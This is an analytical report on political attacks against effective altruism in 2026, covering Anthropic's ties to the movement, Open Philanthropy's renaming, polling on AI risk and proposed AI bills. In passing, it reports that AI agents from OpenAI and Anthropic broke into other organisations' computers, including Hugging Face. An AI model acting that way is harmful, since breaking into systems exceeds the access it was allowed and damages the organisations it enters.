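The imbalance may be causing more conservatives to leave, which would widen it. Among people who answered the survey in 2022, its researchers could not find 2024 responses from 85% of those on the centre right and 83% of those on the right, compared with 73% on the centre left and 77% on the left. This is weak evidence that conservatives are leaving faster, because the two right-leaning groups had only 79 people combined and someone who used a different email address could be counted as missing.

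Forlini calls the movement a textbook target for Trump, and notes that some members support open borders or regard gender as a social construct. Opponents have circulated such views on social media to discredit the rest of the movement. The movement also has critics among Democrats. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and that their claims about AI safety were "bullshit".

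## How the organisations and the movement have answered

People and organisations that critics link to effective altruism have responded in four main ways: some say they don't belong to it, some change their own name or stop using the movement's name, some defend it openly, and some look for allies with no connection to it.

### Anthropic's denials

When Wired asked Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, about effective altruism in 2025, she said she was "not the expert" on it, didn't "identify with that terminology" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write Claude's constitution, told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member, according to Curi and Caputo.

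Anthropic had plenty of reasons to distance itself from effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had disgraced the movement, had also invested in Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company later told buyers of its shares that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also warned them that the Pentagon dispute could put off customers however the courts ruled. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, but Anthropic had already seen customers become worried in February.

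The Wired quotes annoyed many effective altruists. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a forum post that followed in March 2025, compares them with a long list of Anthropic's ties to effective altruism. The table below combines that list with what other sources have reported.

| Kind of tie | The record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges | Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th | Early support for the movement's kind of giving, but little about their views today |
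| Investors | Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried all invested early | The movement's biggest donors helped to pay for the company's growth |
| Family | Daniela Amodei married Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and ran Open Philanthropy. Askell was once married to William MacAskill | A continuing personal tie in the Amodeis' case and a past one in Askell's |
| Staff | Many early employees came from the movement | A strong influence on the early company, probably weaker now that it employs more than 5,000 people |
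| Trustees | The three trustees listed in March 2025 were the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long funded | A formal tie, since the trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors |

The list of trustees is out of date. Anthropic has since appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve who is not regarded as a movement insider. The trustees also have less power than the table may suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

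None of this proves that the Amodeis are effective altruists. The movement has no membership roll, and people can sign a pledge in their twenties and later decide that the label doesn't suit them. Someone with many ties to the movement can therefore truthfully deny being a member, but neither Amodei could truthfully deny having ties to it. Journalists can easily turn one denial into the other. In an AFP report published by eNCA as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a photo caption says that Dario Amodei denies "any link" to the movement, but the article says only that he "distances himself" from it.

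The answers Daniela Amodei and Askell gave Wired were misleading, although neither denied that there were ties and Wired gave readers the facts by printing the family connections next to the answers. Someone who read only Askell's answer would picture a company like Google, where an employee might happen to sit next to an effective altruist at lunch. Amodei's claim to be no expert is harder to defend, given whom she married. A commenter on the forum found the couple's 2017 wedding page, which said they were "both excited about effective altruism". Others thought it was unfair to quote a wedding page, and it was hardly necessary, since the marriage itself showed her connection to the movement.

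An Anthropic employee gave a much better description in the same discussion. The employee, who identifies as an effective altruist and knows many colleagues who do, called the company "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large company but vastly less so than the movement's own organisations. The employee added that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from people associated with the movement. Daniela Amodei has since given a fair answer, which she could have given to Wired. She compared her position to that of someone who shares some of a political ideology without belonging to the party.

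The denials have lost Anthropic some trust among people who were inclined to like it. The forum poster thinks the company cares about safety, but now trusts it less to be honest when the stakes are higher. This loss is serious because Anthropic asks the public to believe its own reports on how dangerous its models are.

### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's grantmaker, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), by its first director of communications, gives several reasons. The organisation wanted to attract other donors, but outsiders still treated it as the same thing as Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, for which it had worked as "outsourced staff" for most of its history. People also confused it with better-known organisations, and "Open" referred partly to a degree of transparency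 it had given up, such as publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, as it did in its early years.

The explanation about donors is plausible. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and had already directed more than twice as much in 2025 by the time of the announcement. A dozen donors had put over $125 million into its fund against lead poisoning. A prospective donor might well hesitate to give to what looked like another couple's foundation.

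Neither announcement mentions effective altruism or the political attacks. Tani suggests that the attacks also mattered, reporting that critical coverage, especially a series of stories in Politico, had bothered the organisation and that it had recently hired more people experienced in political communications. Both explanations are probably right. The leadership had discussed a new name in February 2025, nine months before David Sacks complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", so the change can't have been a reply to him. It came more than a year after the Politico stories and could have been meant to help the organisation move past them.

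The renaming would have been a very poor way to hide the funder's ties to effective altruism. The old name didn't contain the words "effective altruism" either, and the organisation announced the change on its website. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles political donors and nonprofits, lists both names together. The funder also restated the beliefs that its opponents find most objectionable, including that people matter equally wherever they were born and that animal suffering counts.

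A less noticed change deserves more criticism. The new website replaces the central grants database with "featured grants" for each fund. The best answer to the charge of covert influence had been that anyone could look up the grants. A reporter who wants a full list will learn less from the organisation's own selection, and critics will assume that it left out the awkward ones.

The organisation also gave up a name that it had spent a decade making respectable. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many effective altruists read, joked that the Jewish philosopher Maimonides had praised anonymous giving, so surely it also counts to build a great reputation and then "change your name so that nobody knows who you are anymore". A fan-made index of his blog records the joke on its page *Coefficient Giving*.

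### "EA-adjacent"

Individuals can distance themselves more quietly by calling themselves "EA-adjacent". The phrase is common enough that members argue about it in *EA adjacency as FTX trauma*, a forum discussion whose title attributes the habit to the Bankman-Fried scandal. One contributor offers a more sympathetic explanation, comparing effective altruists to a liberal Episcopalian who might prefer not to admit to being a Christian to someone who has only ever heard of Mormons.

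The phrase "adjacent to effective altruism" is accurate for some people, such as a machine-learning researcher who once took a grant from the movement and goes to its conferences for the AI talks. Someone who took the pledge, works for one of the movement's organisations and lives with three of its members is using the phrase to avoid saying whether they are an effective altruist.

Each person who avoids the label benefits a little but harms everybody else in the movement. In the argument over Anthropic, one commenter called this a "tragedy of the commons", because the movement loses its association with people who would improve its reputation. The effect may reinforce itself. If moderate and successful members stop using the name, outsiders will mostly see it attached to Bankman-Fried and to people with very strong views about shrimp welfare, which gives the next moderate member another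 reason to drop it.

Two moves to Anthropic in 2025 show the choice between keeping quiet and explaining publicly. Karnofsky joined in January to work on safety strategy, and the company didn't announce it. Fortune (2025) reported the hiring in February, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile. The silence delayed the news by a few weeks and led to a headline that made the move sound secret. In November Joe Carlsmith announced his own move from Open Philanthropy in a long essay explaining why he was joining an AI company. He told readers that he had shown the text to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. Critics can use the essay as evidence of a revolving door, but they could have found the move on LinkedIn anyway.

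### The movement defends itself

The administration's attacks in September 2026 persuaded some prominent effective altruists to answer under the movement's name. Peter Singer did so in a newsletter on 20 October, using both the argument about drowning children and an argument about AI. He points out that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI systems might not do what people wanted, and that agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had since broken into other organisations' computers. He also cites a poll in which more than two thirds of Americans were worried about the pace of AI development, and says that he isn't a "doomer".

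The break-ins support the old warnings, though they are far less serious than the extinction that the movement fears most. Singer also says that effective altruists "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for a slower pace. He means this as praise, but it would also serve as evidence for the White House memo's accusation that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline". Anyone who defends the movement by its achievements has to admit that it has influence and explain why that influence is legitimate, which Singer doesn't try to do.

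Singer spends much of his reply on President Trump's approval rating, tax cuts and cuts to foreign aid. The aid cuts are relevant, since he thinks they have killed many of the people bednet donors are trying to save, but the approval rating isn't. Most effective altruists already lean left, and a conservative who is undecided about AI will learn from Singer mainly that they dislike the president.

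The Centre for Effective Altruism has tried a friendlier approach. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the attention was a chance to explain them. He said it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", because global health has received much more money for years. Moore's estimates for 2025 support him for the movement as a whole, but Jacobin's figures for the movement's largest funder suggest the opposite.

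Robinson was also one of the three Anthropic trustees on the forum post's list in March 2025. AFP's article describes the movement's ties to Anthropic at some length but doesn't mention that he was a trustee. A spokesman explaining those ties should first disclose any he has himself.

The movement also has trouble giving a single account of itself because nobody is in charge of it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that he was glad nobody was, even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told". He is probably right to be glad, since an official leader would make the movement look more like the cult its critics describe.

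MacAskill had already shown little interest in making the movement sound more normal. In 2025 he argued for AI welfare in the forum essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, and the memo's warning of "machine minds over Americans" came within a year. In the same essay he worried that people could use AI to seize power, a concern that would be much easier to explain to the movement's opponents, many of whom share it.

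### Warnings from people outside the movement

Safety advocates can also try to make the label irrelevant. Calling a warning effective altruism is unconvincing if a general, a bishop and a Trump supporter all give it. Coefficient Giving's communications director, Naina Bajekal, made a limited version of this argument when she told Tani that the funder's concern about AI was "a common-sense view shared by leaders across the political spectrum".

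The best-documented coalition produced the MisAnthropic Statement. Its organisers call it a "rare coalition of prominent figures" in Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). They were attacking Anthropic and had no wish to defend effective altruism, but the statement also helps them answer the charge that safety warnings are Anthropic's marketing. Steven Adler likewise told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

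A coalition this broad can agree on very little. Its statement is three sentences about one company, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, would presumably have refused to sign if it had also asked for a pause. Such allies can also turn against the movement. The statement criticises Anthropic for appealing to the greater good, which is close to a criticism of effective altruism itself.

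Open Philanthropy has funded the Center for AI Safety, so a determined critic can call even this coalition a product of the network. Removing every signatory with a tie to the movement would still leave Steven Pinker, Oliver Hart and Judea Pearl, and nobody has suggested that Moskovitz directs their views. But the organisation that published the statement does have ties to the movement, and it should disclose them to anyone it asks to sign.

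The letter to the president from Humans First, the campaign aimed at Trump supporters, won backing from people whom effective altruists could not have persuaded by arguing about future generations. But the campaign's roots in effective altruism came out later, when the Washington Examiner wrote about them, and critics then had an example of effective altruists in disguise.

Support is most convincing when it comes from groups with their own long-standing reasons for giving it. The Cato Institute was defending free speech long before Anthropic existed, so donor influence isn't needed to explain why it backed the company in court.

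### Damned either way

Organisations with ties to effective altruism help critics who say that a network controls AI policy if they admit those ties, and critics who say that the network is hiding if they deny them.

Orlowski (2026) wrote in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* that the reaction to the Wall Street Journal's February 2026 profile of Askell had exposed an influence "previously kept well hidden". This is wrong, because Wired had described Anthropic's links to the movement a year earlier and Politico had been writing about the movement's money since 2023. But Askell's own remark that effective altruism was not a theme makes Orlowski's claim easier to believe.

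Shultz goes further and divides Anthropic's newly rich employees into effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight" and people who are at least curious about effective altruism. Employees can't refute this by rejecting the label, because anyone who rejects it may be counted as hiding.

Organisations can't win over critics like these, so they should think about readers who haven't made up their minds. If Anthropic admits its ties, those readers will want to know whether the ties affect its decisions, and the company can answer with evidence, such as who stayed out of which decision. If it plays the ties down and a reader finds out, that reader will wonder whether the company is honest, and what it says about itself won't help much.

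Playing down the ties could still benefit a company if few readers found out. Suppose that admitting the ties loses the company one point of trust with every reader, and that evasion loses it three points with each reader who notices. Evasion is then the better choice only if fewer than one reader in three finds out. In early 2025 that may have been a safe assumption, and one commenter on the forum guessed that only about 20% of people even in the tech industry had heard of effective altruism. It was much less safe by September 2026, when the White House was circulating a memo about "the Anthropic knot". The people most likely to find out are also reporters, officials and possible recruits, whose opinions matter more to the company than the average reader's.

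Being candid about ties to the movement is riskier for some organisations than for others. A bednet charity can admit to being part of the movement and lose very little. A company that sells to the Pentagon has seen the Defense Secretary use the movement's name while announcing a ban, and might reasonably fear that a frank statement would be used in the next such announcement.

Anthropic has answered other political accusations more directly. When critics said its models were unusually biased against conservatives, Dario Amodei responded in a statement that Anthropic published in October 2025. He cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that had found Anthropic's main model less biased than most competitors' models, and he conceded that no company's model is balanced in every reply. He could address the company's ties to effective altruism the same way, by stating the facts and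 admitting the awkward ones.

### Has any of these answers worked?

Nobody seems to have compared these responses properly, and most of the available evidence concerns what failed to stop the attacks. Dario Amodei still appeared in the White House memo despite Anthropic's denials. Even on Singer's newsletter, a reader responded with a comment about "the EAs running tech companies". Ten months after the renaming, Fox News put Moskovitz's name and the words "effective altruism" in the same headline. These cases don't prove that the denials and the new name were useless, because the attacks might have been worse without them.

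The signs of success are just as hard to interpret. Coefficient Giving's money from other donors more than doubled in 2025, but that happened before it changed its name. Robinson told AFP that the movement was "on an up", pointing to attendance at its New York conference in October. But he runs the organisation behind the conference, and the people who paid to attend are not the public the movement needs to persuade. Their attendance does suggest that the attacks hadn't frightened off existing supporters.

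A simple experiment would tell organisations much more. Researchers could show three groups the same warning about AI from a company, followed by a denial of ties to effective altruism, a frank account of them or no comment. They would then tell all three groups about the ties and ask how much each person trusted the warning. A fourth group could read the same warning from someone with no link to the movement. If people trusted the warning more after the frank account than after the denial, Anthropic would have a commercial reason to be candid as well as a moral one.

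### What full disclosure would contain

GiveWell's account of its ties to Coefficient Giving is a useful model. On a page first published in 2017 and updated in December 2025, GiveWell explains that Coefficient Giving began as GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, separated from GiveWell in June 2017, and has its own governing body. GiveWell also says it caps support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses, so it could probably survive a quarrel with its largest supporter. But the cap doesn't apply to the far larger sums that Coefficient Giving sends to the charities GiveWell recommends, so GiveWell still has a reason to stay on good terms.

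An organisation that wanted to settle questions about its ties to effective altruism would publish the following and keep it up to date:

1. Its main donors or investors, with amounts, dates and the share of its budget that each provides. If an intermediary passed the money on, it should name the original donor or admit that it can't.
2. Any large holdings those donors have in AI companies that the organisation studies, tests or writes about.
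3. Jobs that its directors and senior staff have held at its funders or at AI companies, and any marriages, family ties or shared homes among people who make decisions about each other's organisations.
4. Who can appoint and remove the people in charge.
5. Which decisions people with a conflict of interest stay out of. A commenter on the forum suggested a barrier between funders with a stake in Anthropic and the staff who choose grants. Tarbell's "firewall" is a promise of this kind, and it would be worth more if an outsider checked it.
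6. A short account, in its own words, of what it took from effective altruism and where it disagrees.

The list leaves out the private beliefs of ordinary employees, who have no duty to make them public. After the Pentagon's posts, a register of effective altruists would also look a lot like a blacklist.

Some of this information comes out only when the law requires it. In 2023 a commenter on *Call to demand answers from Anthropic*, another forum post, asked the company to publish its directors, its bylaws and a list of its shareholders. Much of that appeared three years later, in the prospectus Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public. A prospectus discloses who owns and controls a company, but it doesn't have to explain its relationship with a social movement.

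Anthropic could describe its ties to effective altruism in a paragraph. It could say that several of its founders supported effective altruist charities early on, that some of the movement's largest donors invested in the company, and that its president is married to a founder of two of the movement's main institutions, who now works on safety at Anthropic. It could add that many employees are effective altruists and many aren't, that the movement has no say in the company's decisions, and that some of the company's fiercest critics are effective altruists. Outsiders can't check the claim about its decisions, but reporters and forum users have already published the rest.

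## What the attacks have done to public opinion and policy

When officials began attacking effective altruism by name in September 2026, hardly any Americans knew what it was. Polls since then show that most Americans still fear AI and want rules for it, and members of Congress have kept proposing strict ones. It is much harder to tell whether the attacks have hurt the movement itself, because the most careful surveys of its reputation date from 2024 and early 2025.

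### How many Americans have heard of it?

People often say they have heard of things they haven't. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research group in the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults and estimated that 12% would say they had heard of effective altruism. But 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented.

To find out who really knew the term, they used a series of checks:

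1. Respondents picked the terms they had heard of from a list that also included unrelated ones.
2. Those who picked effective altruism said whether they had at least a basic understanding of it.
3. Those who said yes explained it in their own words.
4. Researchers read the explanations. An answer passed the stringent test if it clearly referred to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to someone associated with the movement. A vaguer answer could still pass the permissive test. Copied definitions didn't count.

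Only 1–2% of adults passed the permissive test, and less than 1% passed the stringent one. Two percent would be about five million people.

Even these estimates may be too high. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, which reports an April 2022 survey of 6,130 people, found that many respondents could work out a decent definition from the words "effective" and "altruism". The survey also asked about "gastronomic realism", an obscure term that only about 3% of the whole sample claimed to know. Among people who passed the stringent test on effective altruism, 10% claimed to know it. The researchers suspected that some of them had looked up effective altruism before explaining it. The tests also miss people who once heard of the movement and forgot what it was, but the researchers thought overcounting was the bigger problem.

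YouGov reported in 2023 that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism, based on a survey of 1,000 people. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, a reply from Rethink Priorities, calls this "exceptionally unlikely to be true". In the 2022 survey, 19% claimed to know the term, close to YouGov's figure, but only 2.6% passed the stringent test. YouGov's respondents were probably recognising two ordinary English words. The FTX scandal doesn't explain YouGov's figure, since Rethink Priorities' *Pulse 2024* found no reliable rise in awareness after the exchange collapsed.

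About 98% of the audience for the Pentagon's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" couldn't have described effective altruism. Someone who had never heard of the movement could tell from the slogan that the government disliked it, but not why.

### What people thought of it before the attacks

The two waves of the survey give a baseline from before the administration's campaign. People who hadn't heard of the movement read a short description and said how they felt about it.

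| | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | 4,890 | About 5,600 |
| Positive about the description | 64% | 57% |
| Negative about it | 9% | 7% |
| Democrats who were positive | 73% | 67% |
| Republicans who were positive | 59% | 50% |

The description was favorable. It said effective altruists use reasoning and evidence to find the best ways of doing good, gave the example of comparing charities, and mentioned AI only at the end, as one of the long-term risks they work on. It did not mention shrimp, digital minds or billionaires. *Pulse 2024* acknowledges that different wording could produce different answers. The White House memo's description, "foreigners over citizens", would surely be less popular with Republicans.

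Republican approval of effective altruism fell by nine points between the survey's two waves, and Democratic approval fell by six. Both drops came before David Sacks complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025 and well over a year before the Pentagon's posts. Trump was cutting foreign aid during the second wave, which may have made helping strangers abroad seem more partisan, though the survey didn't test this. If a new survey finds that Republicans like the movement less than they did in 2025, the attacks may explain only part of the drop, since Republican approval was already falling.

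Among people who knew of the movement in 2025, 65–70% felt positive and 20–28% felt negative. These percentages come from small samples. Only 73 respondents passed either test in the 2024 wave, so a figure of 70% could easily be off by 10 points. Nine of the 73 mentioned FTX when they explained what effective altruism was. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of those with a negative view.

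The 2025 wave found a similar pattern. Among those who passed the stringent test, people who had heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, while people who hadn't rated it 5.6. The scandal probably caused some of this difference, but people who follow business news may have other reasons to be suspicious of a movement with rich donors.

Memories of FTX are fading. The share of adults who claimed to know the name fell from 19% to 16% between the two waves. If the administration stops talking about effective altruism, people may forget its attacks too.

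### A majority among those who know it

On 1 October 2026, two weeks after the attacks began, *The Economist* published *How effective altruism conquered the world*. Peter Singer cites it in his newsletter as showing that the movement "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its ideas. He gives no percentage, sample size or question wording, and as one of the movement's founders he has a motive to present the result favourably.

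Even taken at face value, a majority doesn't show that the attacks failed, because about two thirds of the people who knew of the movement already felt positive about it in early 2025. If the new figure were 55%, support would have fallen by 10 points or more, and Singer could still truthfully call it a majority.

The group of people who know of the movement has probably changed too. In 2025, people who knew of it tended to be younger, richer and better educated than other Americans. Some people have since learned of it from Trump officials. If they now count as familiar with it, average approval among people who know of it could fall without anybody changing their mind. Researchers could better measure the effect of the attacks by repeating the 2025 description word for word and comparing the answers by party.

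The attacks brought the movement attention. Forlini asked in September whether making it an enemy would "neutralize it" or give it "the biggest platform it's ever had". Within weeks, according to Singer, *The Economist* was calling it "this century's biggest idea" on its cover.

### Fear of AI in the same weeks

Pollsters asked Americans about AI far more often than about effective altruism. In the *Politico* poll, which surveyed 2,064 adults online, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) divides that 63% into 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. When respondents had to choose, 48% chose to pause AI development and 31% chose to continue it.

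Forlini cites this poll as a sign that opposition to AI has grown since the administration began its campaign. The poll can't show that, because the pollsters interviewed people between 13 and 15 September and the Pentagon posted its slogan on the 14th. Many respondents must have answered before they could have heard of the campaign. The poll is better treated as a second baseline.

Later polls found that most Americans were still worried about AI, despite Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), published on 8 October, reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast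 and only 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

It's less clear whether worry rose or fell after the attacks began. When Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rise. If concern did rise, events other than the attacks may have caused it. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in September Jacob Coxon resigned with his warning and the heads of the largest AI companies asked for a slowdown.

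The polls also suggest why discrediting the people who warn about AI might not make the public less afraid. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, about the same share as feared for human survival. In the *Politico* poll, 26% thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction were marketing their products, while about half thought they meant it. Many Americans evidently distrust AI's makers and also fear AI, perhaps partly because of that distrust. An official who shows that Anthropic is self-interested may make these people more worried.

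Even with its strongest argument, about China, the administration doesn't seem to have persuaded most people. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults rated competing with China as highly important for the government, compared with eight in ten for human control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That question didn't mention China, and support would probably have been lower if the stated tradeoff had been falling behind China.

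### Republicans and Democrats

Americans disagree about AI along party lines, but less than they do about many other issues. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

The Economist/YouGov (2026) found a much wider gap a few days later. In its survey of 1,401 registered voters, conducted from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". The polls' different wording is a simpler explanation for the wider gap than Republicans following their president within a week. A person who sees a moderate risk would count as worried in the first poll but not in the second. The two polls also grouped people differently, the first by past vote and the second by party.

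Forlini reports that some people fear the attacks will destroy the common ground that was forming on AI rules. The fear is reasonable because voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. If it came true, repeated polls would show Republican support for safety rules falling while Democratic support held steady. By October, any such split had not gone far enough to give either party an advantage on AI. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

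However, the administration may not need to change anyone's opinion of AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from just before the summer, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A politician can safely ignore a fear that doesn't decide anyone's vote. If the attacks got more people talking about AI, they may have made that fear harder to ignore.

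### An experiment on the name

None of these polls shows whether people would turn against a safety rule after learning that effective altruists support it. Researchers could test this by asking four randomly chosen groups about the same rule, such as Quinnipiac's independent safety standards. Each group would read something different about its supporters:

1. Nothing.
2. That groups linked to "globally neutral advocacy", the invented movement, support it.
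3. That groups linked to effective altruism support it.
4. The same as group 3, plus the White House memo's claim that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens".

Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show whether effective altruism's name does more harm than any unfamiliar name would, and comparing groups 3 and 4 would show the effect of the attack. Because so few people know of the movement, its name alone probably makes little difference to the general public, so most of any effect should appear in group 4.

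If support starts at 86%, the researchers would need about 860 people in each group, or 3,440 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop. They should also analyze Republicans separately, since the administration has the best chance of persuading them. If Republican support starts at 75%, the same test would need about 1,250 Republicans in each group. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell people in group 2 that the movement described to them was fictitious.

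This would still measure only the public. The name may matter much more among congressional staff, officials and reporters, who are far more likely to have heard of it. *Pulse 2024* mentions work at elite American universities suggesting that awareness there could average more than 10%, and many people who write laws attended such universities. A legislator's adviser who has read about FTX and "the Anthropic knot" might advise against a bill because of who supports it, and a survey of voters would not detect that.

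### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of them is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go beyond that:

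- **The FRONTIER Act**, in a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

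The attacks evidently didn't deter legislators from proposing strict rules. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, includes a power to slow AI down, an idea that officials repeatedly called dangerous in September. Jay Obernolte, another Republican, introduced an amended FRONTIER Act in July, before the attacks.

One Republican is very few, but that doesn't show that the campaign scared off the rest. Many Republicans disliked regulating business long before they heard of effective altruism, and some want to avoid a fight with a president of their own party. Obernolte would make a better test because he supported a safety bill before September, and in October the *Stanford Review* tied his bill to a supposed plot by effective altruists. If he now abandoned such bills and gave the movement as his reason, that would be much better evidence than a no vote from someone who had always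 opposed them.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump softened his tone in the two months after he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, 2026). In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping that month, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

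Trump has conceded much less in policy. According to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He has also endorsed a federal override of state AI laws, while all three proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. He could therefore sincerely accept guardrails and still veto all three proposals.

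Several things could explain the softer tone. Two thirds of the country disapproved of how he was handling AI, and a midterm election was approaching. He was also negotiating with China, and it would have been hard to discuss joint precautions against something he had called a hoax. The attacks on effective altruism may have made the change easier, since a politician who has condemned the "doomers" can accept some of what they want without seeming to join them. The attacks may also have had nothing to do with it. The order of events fits all of these explanations.

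If officials meant the campaign to discredit concern about AI, it had not persuaded the president by November. Three weeks after the hoax remark, he set up a task force, which ordered a report on AI risk at its first meeting.

### Appointments, contracts, grants and hiring

Anthropic's military business is the clearest loss in which effective altruism's name came up, but the company's refusal to accept a contract term is enough to explain it. The name may have helped Pete Hegseth justify a harsher punishment.

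The effect on appointments is harder to judge. The same charge didn't stop NIST from appointing Paul Christiano in 2024, but that was under President Biden. An administration that posts slogans against effective altruism is unlikely to hire anyone known to belong to it, and people who expect a rejection may never apply. A list of failed nominations would not include people who were passed over or who never applied.

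Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest source of money, is fairly safe from public opinion because it depends mainly on one couple, whose fortune rises and falls with technology shares rather than the movement's popularity. It had made many of its 2026 grants before the attacks, so 2027 will be the first full year in which a change could appear. Small donors may be more sensitive to public opinion. Giving What We Can could compare how many people signed its pledge in the last months of 2026 and in the same months of 2025, though interest in AI has brought the movement new attention that might hide a loss.

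The effect on recruitment is just as hard to judge, because the growth the Centre for Effective Altruism reported was for 2025. Individuals may also be harmed in ways that such figures don't measure. In November 2024, long before the administration took an interest, someone published a post titled "Can I put EA on my resume?" on the movement's forum.

Horizon's fellowship could provide a better measure, because its fellows need a legislator to accept them. Members of both parties have hosted them. If the next class, which starts by August 2027, has hardly any Republican hosts while Republican offices still take fellows from other programmes, the label will probably have reduced the movement's access to Congress.
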